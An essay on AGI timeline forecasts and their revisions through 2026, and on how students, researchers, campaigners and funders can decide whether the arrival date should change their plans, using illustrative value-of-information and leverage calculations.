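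*AI 2027* already described a faster timeline than its authors expected when they published it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that about four outcomes in five would be slower, but many readers took the title as a prediction.

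Opinion then moved towards later dates. Wiblin (2026) recalls that short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, but that by the end of the year people's dates were later than before those models came out. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Guardian reported that an expert had delayed his date for the possible destruction of humanity, and the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI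 2027* that such articles contained substantial errors.

By April the dates were getting earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed, and coding agents had become much more useful. Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace software engineers, from three years of human work to one. This changed how he interpreted the measurements, and it moved his date as new data would have.

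In August, Lifland and colleagues had three forecasting methods, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. Using Kokotajlo's estimates, all three gave similar dates, which made him more confident. Three months later, METR's work at Anthropic surprised them. They infer from it that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast as before. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three from their model, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

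This could mean that something unlikely happened, that METR's estimate is too high, or that the model was wrong. Suppose someone in August thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and also thought a better one would have given this result a 30% chance. The result should then raise that 10% to about 45% (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 if the model was badly wrong, against 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 if it was sound). The group looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusion.

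That matters because one of the group's new methods relies on the same model. The group kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up matched METR's figure. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date became later. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Because the earliest date comes from a model that has just failed a test, the later ones deserve at least as much attention.

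Other people read the same evidence and changed their views less. In the thezvi blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Planning on a spread of dates

Ord's essay for Forethought recommends "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons is that people who know the subject well disagree. Anyone who is sure of a narrow range must think that equally well-informed people with other ranges are almost certainly mistaken, yet in about half of such disagreements the other person sees more clearly. He also points out that the experts themselves give wide ranges. A forecast by Kokotajlo implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the present US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24%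 later still. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that relied on transformative AI arriving then would be wrong about two times in three.

Ord applies this to his own work. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and he thinks a book takes about five years to have much effect. On those figures, a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He hesitated to write his last book, *The Precipice*, because AGI might have been too close, but he is glad he wrote it. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI.

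A wide spread of credible dates is no reason to pick whichever one you like. Ord illustrates the mistake with a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider no eruption credible. Ord also thinks it unwise to wait until the date becomes clear, since by then it will probably be too late for anything but crude measures.

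One reader objected that the milestone in Ord's essay is vague. Ord means AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, or to make half of all people permanently unemployable, or to double the rate of technological progress, and these could arrive years apart. Ord agreed but defended the vagueness, because a precise milestone such as "able to do 99% of remote jobs" would make the forecast depend on the last few jobs, some of which people may keep for legal reasons. His defence works for someone who wants to influence AI before it transforms the world, but less well for someone deciding whether to train as a translator.

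Another reader agreed that the spread should be wide but thought most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on early arrival. In his view, effort counts for more if AGI comes soon, and work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AGI comes late. He also thought an early date more likely than Ord does, giving about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, though that milestone may come before Ord's. A third reader asked how to explain a distribution to friends. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

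Ord wrote before METR's November findings, so his one-in-five estimate may now be too low, but his argument for a wide range of dates doesn't depend on it. Zvi, who expects much faster progress, also says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback should AGI take longer.

### Forecasting when the decisions fall

On the question "timelines to what?", the blog Multiplier argues that people who want to influence AI should forecast when the most important decisions about it will be made. Some may come before AGI and some after, so their timing also forms a distribution.

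The blog's example is a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. After graduating, its holder is 40% more effective than they would otherwise be until the end of 2036, when the degree stops mattering. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because skipping the degree gives seven years of work at normal effectiveness and taking it gives five years at 1.4 times that. If the student replaces the single date with a distribution over four-year periods, roughly matching presidential terms, taking the degree is slightly better.

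The blog then replaces arrival dates with the importance of decisions. It uses rough figures from Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who puts much of the importance later than the technical milestones:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Effect of a unit of work | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
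| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

With the shares in the second column, someone who starts work at once covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance by the end of 2036. The student misses the first 15 but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63 from the rest, so the degree scores higher. The third column adjusts for leverage, the expected effect of a unit of effort if AGI arrives in a particular period. The blog assumes that work has more effect if AGI comes early, because fewer people are working on the problem and it is easier to guess which companies and politicians will matter. After this adjustment, starting at once scores 87 and the degree about 60. The degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even.

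The answer depends heavily on the assumption that early work is 3 times as effective as work between 2029 and 2036. The blog took that figure from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and says it may be totally wrong. With Greenblatt's shares, the two options tie if early work is only 1.2 times as effective. A student who is unsure about the multiplier won't get a clear answer from this calculation, but will know which assumption to examine.

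People with other aims need to know other dates. A nurse considering a mortgage wants to know when hospitals might need fewer nurses, and the year an AI company automates its own research is only indirect evidence about that. She might reasonably give more weight to the record on employment than to the one on mathematics.

### Forecasts that people can prevent

Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. They decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, and their November dates rest on much the same assumption.

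A forecast of this kind is like a dentist's warning that a patient will lose a tooth by spring without treatment. If the patient has the treatment and keeps the tooth, the dentist was not wrong. Similarly, a treaty that delayed AGI until 2035 would make "AGI in 2027" false without showing that the forecasters had misjudged the technology. Forecasters could use this to excuse any missed date, since companies will always have delayed something. They can guard against this by saying beforehand how large a slowdown would count as a valid excuse.

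Someone deciding whether to campaign for a slowdown needs a forecast that assumes no slowdown, because that is what the campaign is trying to prevent. For planning a career, the forecast also needs to account for the chance that the campaign succeeds. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if governments do, and there is a 25% chance that they will. The probability to use for the career plan is then about 48% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%).

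### Combining several views

Someone who finds more than one forecast believable can give each a weight and average the probabilities. The numbers below are illustrative. In the early view, AI research soon speeds itself up. In the middle view, progress is steady with some delays, and in the late view, research stalls on something such as continual learning. All three views are about the same milestone and allow for a slowdown.

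| | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2032 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early view | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Middle view | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| Late view | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Weights of 40, 40 and 20 | 31% | 56% | 74% |
| Weights of 60, 30 and 10 | 41% | 67% | 83% |
| Weights of 20, 40 and 40 | 19% | 41% | 61% |

With weights of 40, 40 and 20, the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 is 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 3, or about 31%. The next row shows the same person after strong news of faster progress. The last row shows someone more sceptical, who still gives AGI almost a one in five chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

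Moving from the first set of weights to the second is justified only if the news was twice as likely on the early view as on the middle one, and three times as likely as on the late one. News that was unlikely on every view can still favour one of them. Kokotajlo's model gave the November speed-up a chance of less than 4%, so the speed-up was unlikely even on the early view. The news still supports that view if the speed-up was less likely on the others, for example 2% or 1%.

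The same news should count only once. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) names METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind November's alarm, and describes the people who most fear such risks as a small world. If five of them move their dates earlier after reading one report, a reader learns how five people interpret it but gets only one new piece of evidence.

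With weights of 40, 40 and 20, the mixture's median falls at about the end of 2031. Someone who plans for that year alone ignores a 31% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and a 26% chance that it comes after 2040 or never.

Among many forecasters, someone will always have the earliest date, and a year of fast progress makes that person look wise whether or not their reasoning was good. Fast progress alone is therefore a weak reason to copy the boldest forecaster. Someone who had followed Kokotajlo's median since April 2025 would have planned for 2028, then late 2029, then mid 2028, and then 2027, all within twenty months. His full distributions would have been a more useful guide, since they were wide enough to make such changes less surprising.

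Averaging works only if the forecasts concern the same event. The midpoint between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the expert panel's 2050 is about 2038, but the first date is for a superhuman AI researcher and the second is for AI that beats most professionals at a reasonable price. To combine the dates, a reader must first estimate how long after the first event the second would happen. A reader who estimates five years would average 2032 with 2050, and the 2032 would rest partly on their own guess.

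## Testing whether the date would change what you do

Weights of 40, 40 and 20 on the three views above give AGI about a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Another month of reading might move that figure to 28% or 35%. That month is worthwhile only if the reader would act differently at 35% than at 28%. People who work on AI risk have argued since at least 2022 about how often a shift like that would change what someone does. Some think timelines should guide almost every plan, while others think talking about timelines has become a way of putting plans off.

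### What a forecast is worth

The value of information is how much better a person expects to choose after learning something than before. To calculate it, she first estimates how good her best option is now. She then estimates how good her best option would be after each piece of news she might receive, and averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. The value of the information is this average minus her first estimate.

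*value of information = average value of the best option after the news − value of the best option now*

If she would choose the same option whatever the news, the two terms are equal and the news is worth nothing to her, even if it greatly changes her beliefs.

Suppose a graduate wants to work on AI policy. She can prepare for a long time, by taking a five-year doctorate, or act now, by joining a campaign group next month. She counts AGI as early if it arrives by the end of 2028, and she scores each option by how much good she thinks she would do. (The scores are illustrative.)

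| | If AGI is early | If AGI is late | Expected value at a 20% chance of early AGI | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long preparation | 2 | 10 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Acting now | 8 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

If she thinks early AGI has a 30% chance, preparation scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 and acting now scores 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6, so she should take the doctorate. Preparation is 4 points better if AGI is late, and acting now is 6 points better if it is early, so her break-even probability, the chance of early AGI at which the two options tie, is 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%.

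News that could move her estimate only between 20% and 38% is worth nothing, because she would take the doctorate anyway. Now suppose a report has two chances in three of lowering her estimate to 20% and one chance in three of raising it to 50%. At 20% she would take the doctorate and expect 8.4, and at 50% she would take the job and expect 7. Her average would be 7.93, against 7.6 without the report, so the report is worth about 0.33. A perfect forecast would let her score 8 in the 30% of cases where AGI is early and 10 in the rest, for an average of 9.4. That is 1.8 more than she would expect without it, so reading about dates can't be worth more than 1.8 to her.

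The gap between the options grows by 0.1 points for each percentage point her estimate moves away from 40%. If strong news raised her estimate to 41%, acting now would be better by only 0.1 points. People may agonise most when two options are this close, even though a wrong choice matters least then.

### Options that suit either date

A robust option is one that does well whether AGI comes early or late. Suppose the graduate finds a university where she could study for the doctorate and organise students at the same time, and she scores this at 8 if AGI is early and 9 if it is late. At a 30% chance of early AGI, its expected value is 8.7. It beats both of her other options whenever that chance is above one in seven, except that it ties with acting now if early AGI is certain. The report that was worth 0.33 is now worth nothing, since she would choose the combined option whether the chance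 was 20% or 50%.

Finding the new option improved her prospects by 1.1 points, more than three times the value of the report. With that option available, evidence that AGI is coming sooner would no longer change her choice, but she would switch back to the ordinary doctorate if new evidence pushed her estimate below 14%.

A compromise can do fairly well on either date and still not be good enough to choose. If the combined option scored only 6 and 8, it would be the best choice only at probabilities between 33% and 50%. At 30%, she would still prefer the ordinary doctorate, and the report would still be worth 0.33. So advice to "pick something robust" helps only people who can find a robust option that is also good.

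### Research that may outlast the time available

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth argued that dates rarely matter to people doing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. He estimated that researchers could build, test and deploy their best current idea in about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, they should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding of the problem, whether they have ten years or a hundred.

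Wentworth's threshold for training people is longer. A research group might have to choose between a brilliant student who needs three to five years of study and an experienced researcher who can contribute now but has little room to improve. Wentworth thought that if AGI was more than about five years away, the group should invest heavily in recruitment and mentoring. He thought the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years could matter a great deal to humanity's chances of survival without changing what a researcher should do now.

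When he wrote this, most forecasters were confident that AGI would not arrive within 18 months. He told a commenter that timelines would matter if there were a "nontrivial probability" of AGI arriving that soon. Eighteen months from December 2026 is the middle of 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project thinks AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work. Five years from December 2026 is the end of 2031, the median of the mixed forecast above. Someone who accepts his thresholds and gives these forecasts any weight should now conclude that the date matters to alignment research.

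*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research*, a reply from the same period, had already accepted both thresholds but rejected his conclusion. Its author thought AGI could arrive at any time in the next 15 years, with a small chance of a sudden breakthrough from an unexpected kind of research. Because as little as five years might remain, the author considered mentoring and research that needs many years in sequence less valuable. The author wanted researchers to build a secure environment for testing dangerous models, since they would eventually need one and would lose little by building it too soon.

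Other researchers cared about the date because it suggests what the technology will be like. Daniel Paleka pointed out that if AGI comes within ten years, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones. If it takes longer, they may not, and methods for understanding today's models might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters but thought people should study that question directly. Adam Jermyn replied that the date is also evidence about the design. For example, if humanity lost the ability to make computer chips, researchers would have time to discover methods that need far less computing power. Wentworth said he would probably accept a narrower version of this argument, in which the time left before the current design reaches AGI affects whether a different design reaches it first.

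The date also affects who can contribute. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, observed that scientists tend to make the early contributions to a technology and engineers the late ones. For example, other people had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their aircraft. He thought that if AGI was less than ten years away, starting a research career that would produce nothing for five years was probably unwise, and that if it was less than five years away, a researcher might do better to become an engineer.

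Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that slow research is still worth doing because AI systems may be able to finish it. When AI becomes capable of alignment research, it will need promising directions to pursue, and people can develop those now even if they can't hope to complete them. This works only if such systems can be trusted to do the research and have time to do it before something goes wrong. If the graduate's doctorate were in alignment and she believed this argument, she might raise the degree's score for early AGI from 2 to 5. Her break-even probability would then rise from 40% to 57%, and a report that raised her estimate to 50% would no longer change her choice. Rethinking what an option is worth can be more useful than looking for a better estimate of the date.

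### Policies worth having on any date

Zach Stein-Perlman warned Wentworth that readers would remember his claim as "timelines don't matter" and forget that it was about alignment research. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI at the time and had spent about a decade in AI policy, made a similar case about policy in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He thought some forecasting was useful, but that people had already done the most valuable part by showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility. Researchers could point to surveys of experts, a book by a co-author of the leading AI textbook, and official reports that took the idea seriously. A slightly better survey was unlikely to persuade anyone who still doubted it.

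He also doubted that accurate forecasts would help much. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, and they were right. Being right didn't help them prepare "*that* much", because they still had to examine each system once it existed, discover risks they could not have foreseen, coordinate with other organisations and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

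Brundage mainly argued that most of the work needed doing no matter when AGI arrived. AI companies needed better ways to assess and manage risk, governments needed capable staff and serious regulation, and researchers needed to make progress on basic safety. This work would also reduce the risks of existing systems. He accepted that people should act differently if AGI was one year away than if it was a hundred years away, but thought smaller differences rarely mattered. He asked for realistic examples that would prove him wrong.

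Carl Shulman offered an example from philanthropy. If a project pays off only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of that justifies spending twice as much for the same result. For projects that could absorb billions, such as funding an AI company or buying chips, this could decide whether to go ahead. An early date also reduces the value of some work outside AI. If a new technology needs 30 years to have an effect and the median date for AGI is 20 years away, AGI will probably come first, and the technology's expected value falls by more than half, assuming AGI would make it redundant. Brundage agreed that funding companies and computing power could be an exception.

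Another example came from a technical researcher, who said that with five years left before AGI, he would try to scale up the best existing methods despite their flaws. With ten, he would look for new ideas that others could scale up later, and with twenty, he would spend more time mentoring people and building the field. The difference between five and ten years mattered a lot to him, much more than the difference between twenty and twenty-five. He guessed that 25 to 50% of AI safety researchers might find better timeline estimates useful in this way.

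Siméon Campos wrote a longer reply, *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), which compared what to do if AGI arrived before 2030 with what to do if it arrived later. Before 2030, he thought, a company already working on AGI would probably build it, and governments would have too little time to do much good. He therefore favoured working with those companies and recruiting senior researchers. After 2030, he expected more governments and companies to be competing and China to be more likely to lead. That made it more valuable to work with governments, train students and build a safety community in China. His recommendations are the kind of example Brundage had asked for, though Campos warned that his probabilities could easily change.

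Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives similar examples. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 than if they do so in 2035 or 2045. Supporting a candidate for a junior political office takes years to have much effect, because the candidate must first rise to a more powerful one. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AGI is close. Forethought agrees with Brundage that many kinds of work are useful across a range of arrival dates, but points out that people cannot always postpone work meant for a late arrival without loss.

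Suppose a policy specialist has to decide which US party to build contacts in. The next presidential term starts in January 2029. If the important decisions come before then, Republican contacts are worth more. If they come later, Democrats have perhaps an even chance of holding the presidency. The specialist might support the same law in both cases. Brundage's argument therefore works better for choosing policies than for deciding how to get them adopted.

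### Dates as a way to persuade other people

A forecast that would not change a reader's own choice may still change somebody else's. Ivan Vendrov suggested that people had studied timelines so heavily because, for many, whether to work on AI safety at all depends on when they expect AGI. He said that far more people face that decision than the choice between two lines of alignment research, and that a clear model showing AGI could come soon had been a good way to convince them to work on safety.

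Brundage later accepted part of this view. In 2024, he wrote that most policymakers won't act unless they think a situation is urgent, so if it is urgent, somebody has to explain why in a way they find credible. His example was COVID, which followed many warnings about pandemics.

Persuading people with dates has drawbacks. An investor who hears that AGI is close but doesn't worry about the danger may put more money into building it. A warning that names a year can also discredit the people who gave it if the year passes without the predicted event. When the *AI 2027* team moved its dates later, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, asked why so many important decisions had depended on "sheer speculation". The team has since moved its dates earlier again, but a politician who remembers only the postponement may not take much notice.

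Someone who uses forecasts to persuade others needs a date she can defend and an honest account of how uncertain it is. She doesn't need to revise it every week, because her audience will rarely care whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 40% or 45%.

### Forecasting as a game

*Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) goes further than Wentworth or Brundage. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue. She argues that people have known for years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close, so they should be working on solutions. She thinks many discuss timelines because they want to have the right answer and because it "feels like a game". In her view, a plan that every new forecast upsets is too fragile, and its owner should find a better one.

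She had seen people abandon good projects because the work would not reach its peak until 2029. They spent months looking for something faster and usually found something worse. Their mistake was to treat the median date as a deadline and to count only what the project would achieve at the end.

Suppose a project would produce 1 unit of benefit in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 4 in 2029. Its owner drops it, spends half of 2027 looking for a faster one, and then produces 2 units a year. By the end of 2028, either plan would have produced 3 units, so switching gains her nothing even if AGI arrives then. If AGI arrives a year later, she has produced 5 units instead of 7.

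The commenter tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a median but denied that people already know what they need to know. He listed several decisions that depend on timing. Campaigners need to know whether the present US administration will make the most important choices about AI, since that affects whom they should try to influence. They also need some idea of whether the people who make those choices will remember what anyone said in 2025. If not, it may be better to do research or train people than to make public statements. Donors have to decide whether to spend their money now or let it grow.

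Another commenter, calebp, thought that even a campaign for a pause depends on timing, because its leaders have to decide how fast to use up their money and volunteers, and whether to prepare for an accident that might alarm the public. Elmore doubts that forecasts are good enough for such plans. She also rejects the idea that campaigners should save their influence for the decisive moment, because she expects PauseAI to gain influence through more time and discussion.

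Elmore presents a pause as a policy that makes sense however fast AI develops. David Manheim supports part of this, saying that if people face 90% unemployment or extinction, they need the same policies whether they have five years or seven, although the politics may differ. Someone could agree with that and still doubt that a public campaign makes sense on every timeline. Campos thought, with 60% confidence, that if AGI was coming before 2030 it was more important to avoid publicising the danger, because governments that learned how powerful AGI could be might join the race to build it. He and Elmore disagree about what a campaign would achieve if AGI came early, and a better estimate of the date would not settle that.

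Elmore conceded to Todd that individual career planning was one of the better reasons to think about timelines, though she still sees people do it badly. Some who asked her for advice had ruled out a doctorate because it would take too long, as if they could achieve nothing until they finished. She pointed out that a doctoral student often has some income, flexible hours and a university full of people to organise, as she had done at Harvard. For someone who can use those years well, a doctorate looks much like the graduate's combined option. Todd agreed that nobody should change plans from month to month because of timelines. He thought many people should keep building skills and organisations that will be useful in the 2030s, even at the risk of being too late.

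### Whose choices depend on the date

Elmore and Brundage are right about people whose work is useful on any plausible AGI timeline. An official who writes rules for testing AI systems would probably write much the same rules whether AGI was coming in 2029 or 2036. A campaigner who has decided a pause is necessary may want to review her tactics now and then, but she has little reason to reconsider the campaign each time a forecaster moves a median forecast by a year.

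Their critics are right about people who are about to make a long commitment that would be hard to reverse, such as students choosing a degree, researchers choosing between quick and slow projects, and policy specialists deciding which politicians to get to know. The date matters to them mainly when they choose. Once the graduate has started her doctorate, she might lose 1 point in work and goodwill by leaving. Leaving would then make sense only at a 50% chance of early AGI, instead of 40%, and the report that was worth 0.33 before she enrolled would be worth nothing.

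Funders have to follow forecasts for longer, because they keep choosing how much to spend. If spending should rise in proportion to the chance of early AGI, a rise from 10% to 20% means doubling the budget. A rise from 20% to 21% means spending only 5% more, so a funder who ignores it will lose very little.

Most people don't work on AI and don't plan to, and few of their daily choices depend on when AGI arrives. Those that do usually involve money or training. A nurse considering a mortgage may find that she would buy the house and keep her job for any AGI arrival date she finds believable. If so, she doesn't need to look into timelines further, though she would have a reason to if she were thinking of leaving nursing for a job that AI might do sooner.

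How much precision anyone needs also depends on how wide their distribution is. In a comment on Campos's post, alexrjl argued that moving a median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. That is true for someone who spreads the probability thinly over many decades, but it was not true for Kokotajlo's August forecast for an Automated Coder, which put much of the probability in 2027. If he had moved every date two years later, his 50% chance by November 2027 would have fallen below 10%, enough to change many plans.

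### Following timelines a few times a year

Someone whose choice does depend on the date can follow the subject without giving it much time.

1. **List the options.** Include carrying on as before, and look for at least one option that might do well on either date.
2. **Find the break-even probability.** Score each option for early and late arrival, using a definition of "early" that fits the plan. If one option is better in both cases, the date is irrelevant. Otherwise, try a range of scores. If the graduate thinks the doctorate could be worth anything from 1 to 5 with early AGI, her break-even lies between 36% and 57%. Her estimate of about 30% is below that whole range, so she can enrol without working out the scores more exactly.
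3. **Name review triggers.** A review trigger is an event or figure, named in advance, that will make a person reconsider a plan. The graduate might choose "two of the forecasts I follow give AGI at least a 40% chance by the end of 2028", provided that they mean roughly the same thing by AGI. She should also name something that would make her less worried, and something from her own life, such as losing her funding.
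4. **Check at fixed dates.** Twice a year may be enough, with an extra check before any deadline that would be expensive to miss. If a trigger occurs between checks, she can bring the next one forward.

A trigger should start a review without deciding its result. When METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, a sensible reader might have reconsidered her plans that week, found that her estimate was still well below her break-even probability, and carried on. Reviewing plans only on fixed dates would be risky in a year like 2026, when the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved sharply between August and November.

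People can spoil this method by reading the news every day. *AI #123*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, says of timelines that "they got longer this week". That may be useful to a professional forecaster, but someone whose estimate is ten points below her break-even will rarely learn anything in a week that she could use. Constant reading can also be distressing, and the scores in the table don't account for that.

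The method also fails if nobody can tell whether a trigger has occurred. "When AGI arrives" is a poor trigger, because some researchers think it already has. "When a company has a superhuman AI researcher" is clearer, but the company may keep it secret, and METR's report on Anthropic shows how much outsiders may not see. Other triggers are easy to observe but come too late. A translator who waits for mass unemployment among translators before retraining will be competing with all the others who waited. She would do better to watch the rates agencies pay, or how much of her work is correcting machine translations.

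People can also use forecasting to put off a decision, since another model or survey will always come out in a few months. Waiting makes sense only if the expected news is worth more than what is lost by delaying. If the graduate would have to wait a year for the report that is worth 0.33, and losing the year would set her back half a point, she should choose now. To avoid waiting indefinitely, she can write down what finding would change her mind and the last day it could still do so. If she can't think of such a finding, she has no reason to wait for the next forecast.

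## Weighing an early arrival against a late one

Someone who wants to influence how AI turns out, and who has found that the date matters to her plans, still has to decide which date to prepare for. The likeliest period is a poor target if her work would make little difference to what happened in it. The usual rule is to multiply two numbers:

*value of effort aimed at a period = probability that AGI arrives in that period × leverage in that period*

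The figures below are illustrative, with leverage measured per unit of effort.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Product | Product if early leverage doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2030 to 2035 | 30% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| After 2035 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With the original leverage figures, she should aim at 2030 to 2035, although AGI is more likely to come after that. If her leverage before 2030 doubles from 1 to 2, that period moves from last place to first, and at 1.5 it ties with 2030 to 2035. Few people could say whether their own early leverage is 1 or 2. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have put far more work into estimating the probabilities than the leverage.

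### Why early scenarios might deserve extra effort

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that people working on AI safety might be neglecting the chance that AI would come within 20 years. Almost everyone then thought it much more likely to come in 20 to 70 years.

His two main reasons, which Multiplier also gives, were that if AI comes soon, people can see better what will help, and each extra year of work should count for more because they will have done less work on the problem by then.

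The second reason comes from a model of problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem might take 10 researchers or 10,000, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra person helps about a hundred times as much in the smaller group.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues and used the medians. They thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that work done now was 1.5 times as well targeted if it came soon, and that the problem would receive ten times as much work in total if it came later:

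*value of early work ÷ value of later work = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3*

This treats the amount of future work as fixed. But a researcher who starts today may attract others, who attract others in turn. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that a 1% increase in all the work done so far would keep the total 1% higher until AI arrived. The wait then no longer reduces the value of an extra researcher, which depends instead on how much work each problem has already received. His colleagues' median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on later AI is about one and a half times as valuable in this model.

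He designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The estimates varied widely. The ratio of total work, for example, ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 in the first model would make early work less than half as valuable as later work. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that there was a serious possibility that more early work was warranted.

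He defined "soon" as by 2035, which covers the first two periods in the table above. Their combined probability is 60%, against 40% for later, so the ratio is 1.5 instead of 0.22. With his other medians unchanged, early work would now come out ahead even under the second model, by 4.5 to 1. But those medians are eleven years old, and many researchers have since studied systems like today's. If late scenarios have now received less than two-thirds as much work as early ones, work on late scenarios still comes out ahead under the second model.

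### Forethought's case against assuming that early is better

Forethought's note, by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers only leverage and leaves readers to estimate the probabilities. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. MacAskill and Taylor accept that early scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, but they think this leaves out many other considerations.

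| Consideration | Which date it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Early | Governments and donors have had less time to respond, so each person adds more |
| Risk of AI taking control from people | Early, for those trying to prevent it | AI would probably improve faster after automation, so there is more risk to remove |
| Access to decision-makers | Early | People who work on AI safety have close ties to today's leading companies, which may not stay in the lead |
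| Authoritarian power | Early | China is more likely to lead if AGI takes longer |
| Other catastrophes | Early | A longer wait leaves more years for a major war or an engineered pandemic |
| Growing resources | Late | Money, staff and knowledge can compound |
| Understanding | Late | Researchers get 8 to 18 more years to work out what to do |
| Speed of change | Late | Slower progress gives institutions more warning, and time to use AI workers that people can still control |
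| Spread of today's AI | Late, weakly | It may improve government and biological defences, but it also spreads misinformation and dangerous knowledge |

Growth in resources could matter a lot. The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and supports much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six.

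MacAskill and Taylor also ask what humanity would gain by preventing an AI takeover. Preventing one is worth less if another disaster is likely to follow. To estimate the chance of a very good future after avoiding a takeover, they each multiplied the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as fewer than 20 people ending up in control of nearly everything.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
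| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both put 2035 first. They think a sudden transition in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to seize power. By 2045, they worry more about China, and MacAskill gives the US only a 50% chance of winning the race by then, compared with 95% in 2027. (Taylor's figures for the separate failures in 2045 multiply to about 0.16, which would narrow her gap a little.)

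The 2035 figure is about 1.3 times the 2027 figure for Taylor and 1.5 times for MacAskill. If someone could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point were automation to come in 2035, the earlier date would offer her more leverage only if she could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 points in 2027 on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. If she also thought 2027 half as likely as 2035, those thresholds would double to 2.6 and 3 points.

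Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would have the required leverage. It doubts that funders would, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. It suggests that funders plan for dates nearer 2035. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it tentatively suggests 2045, because their work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely with more time.

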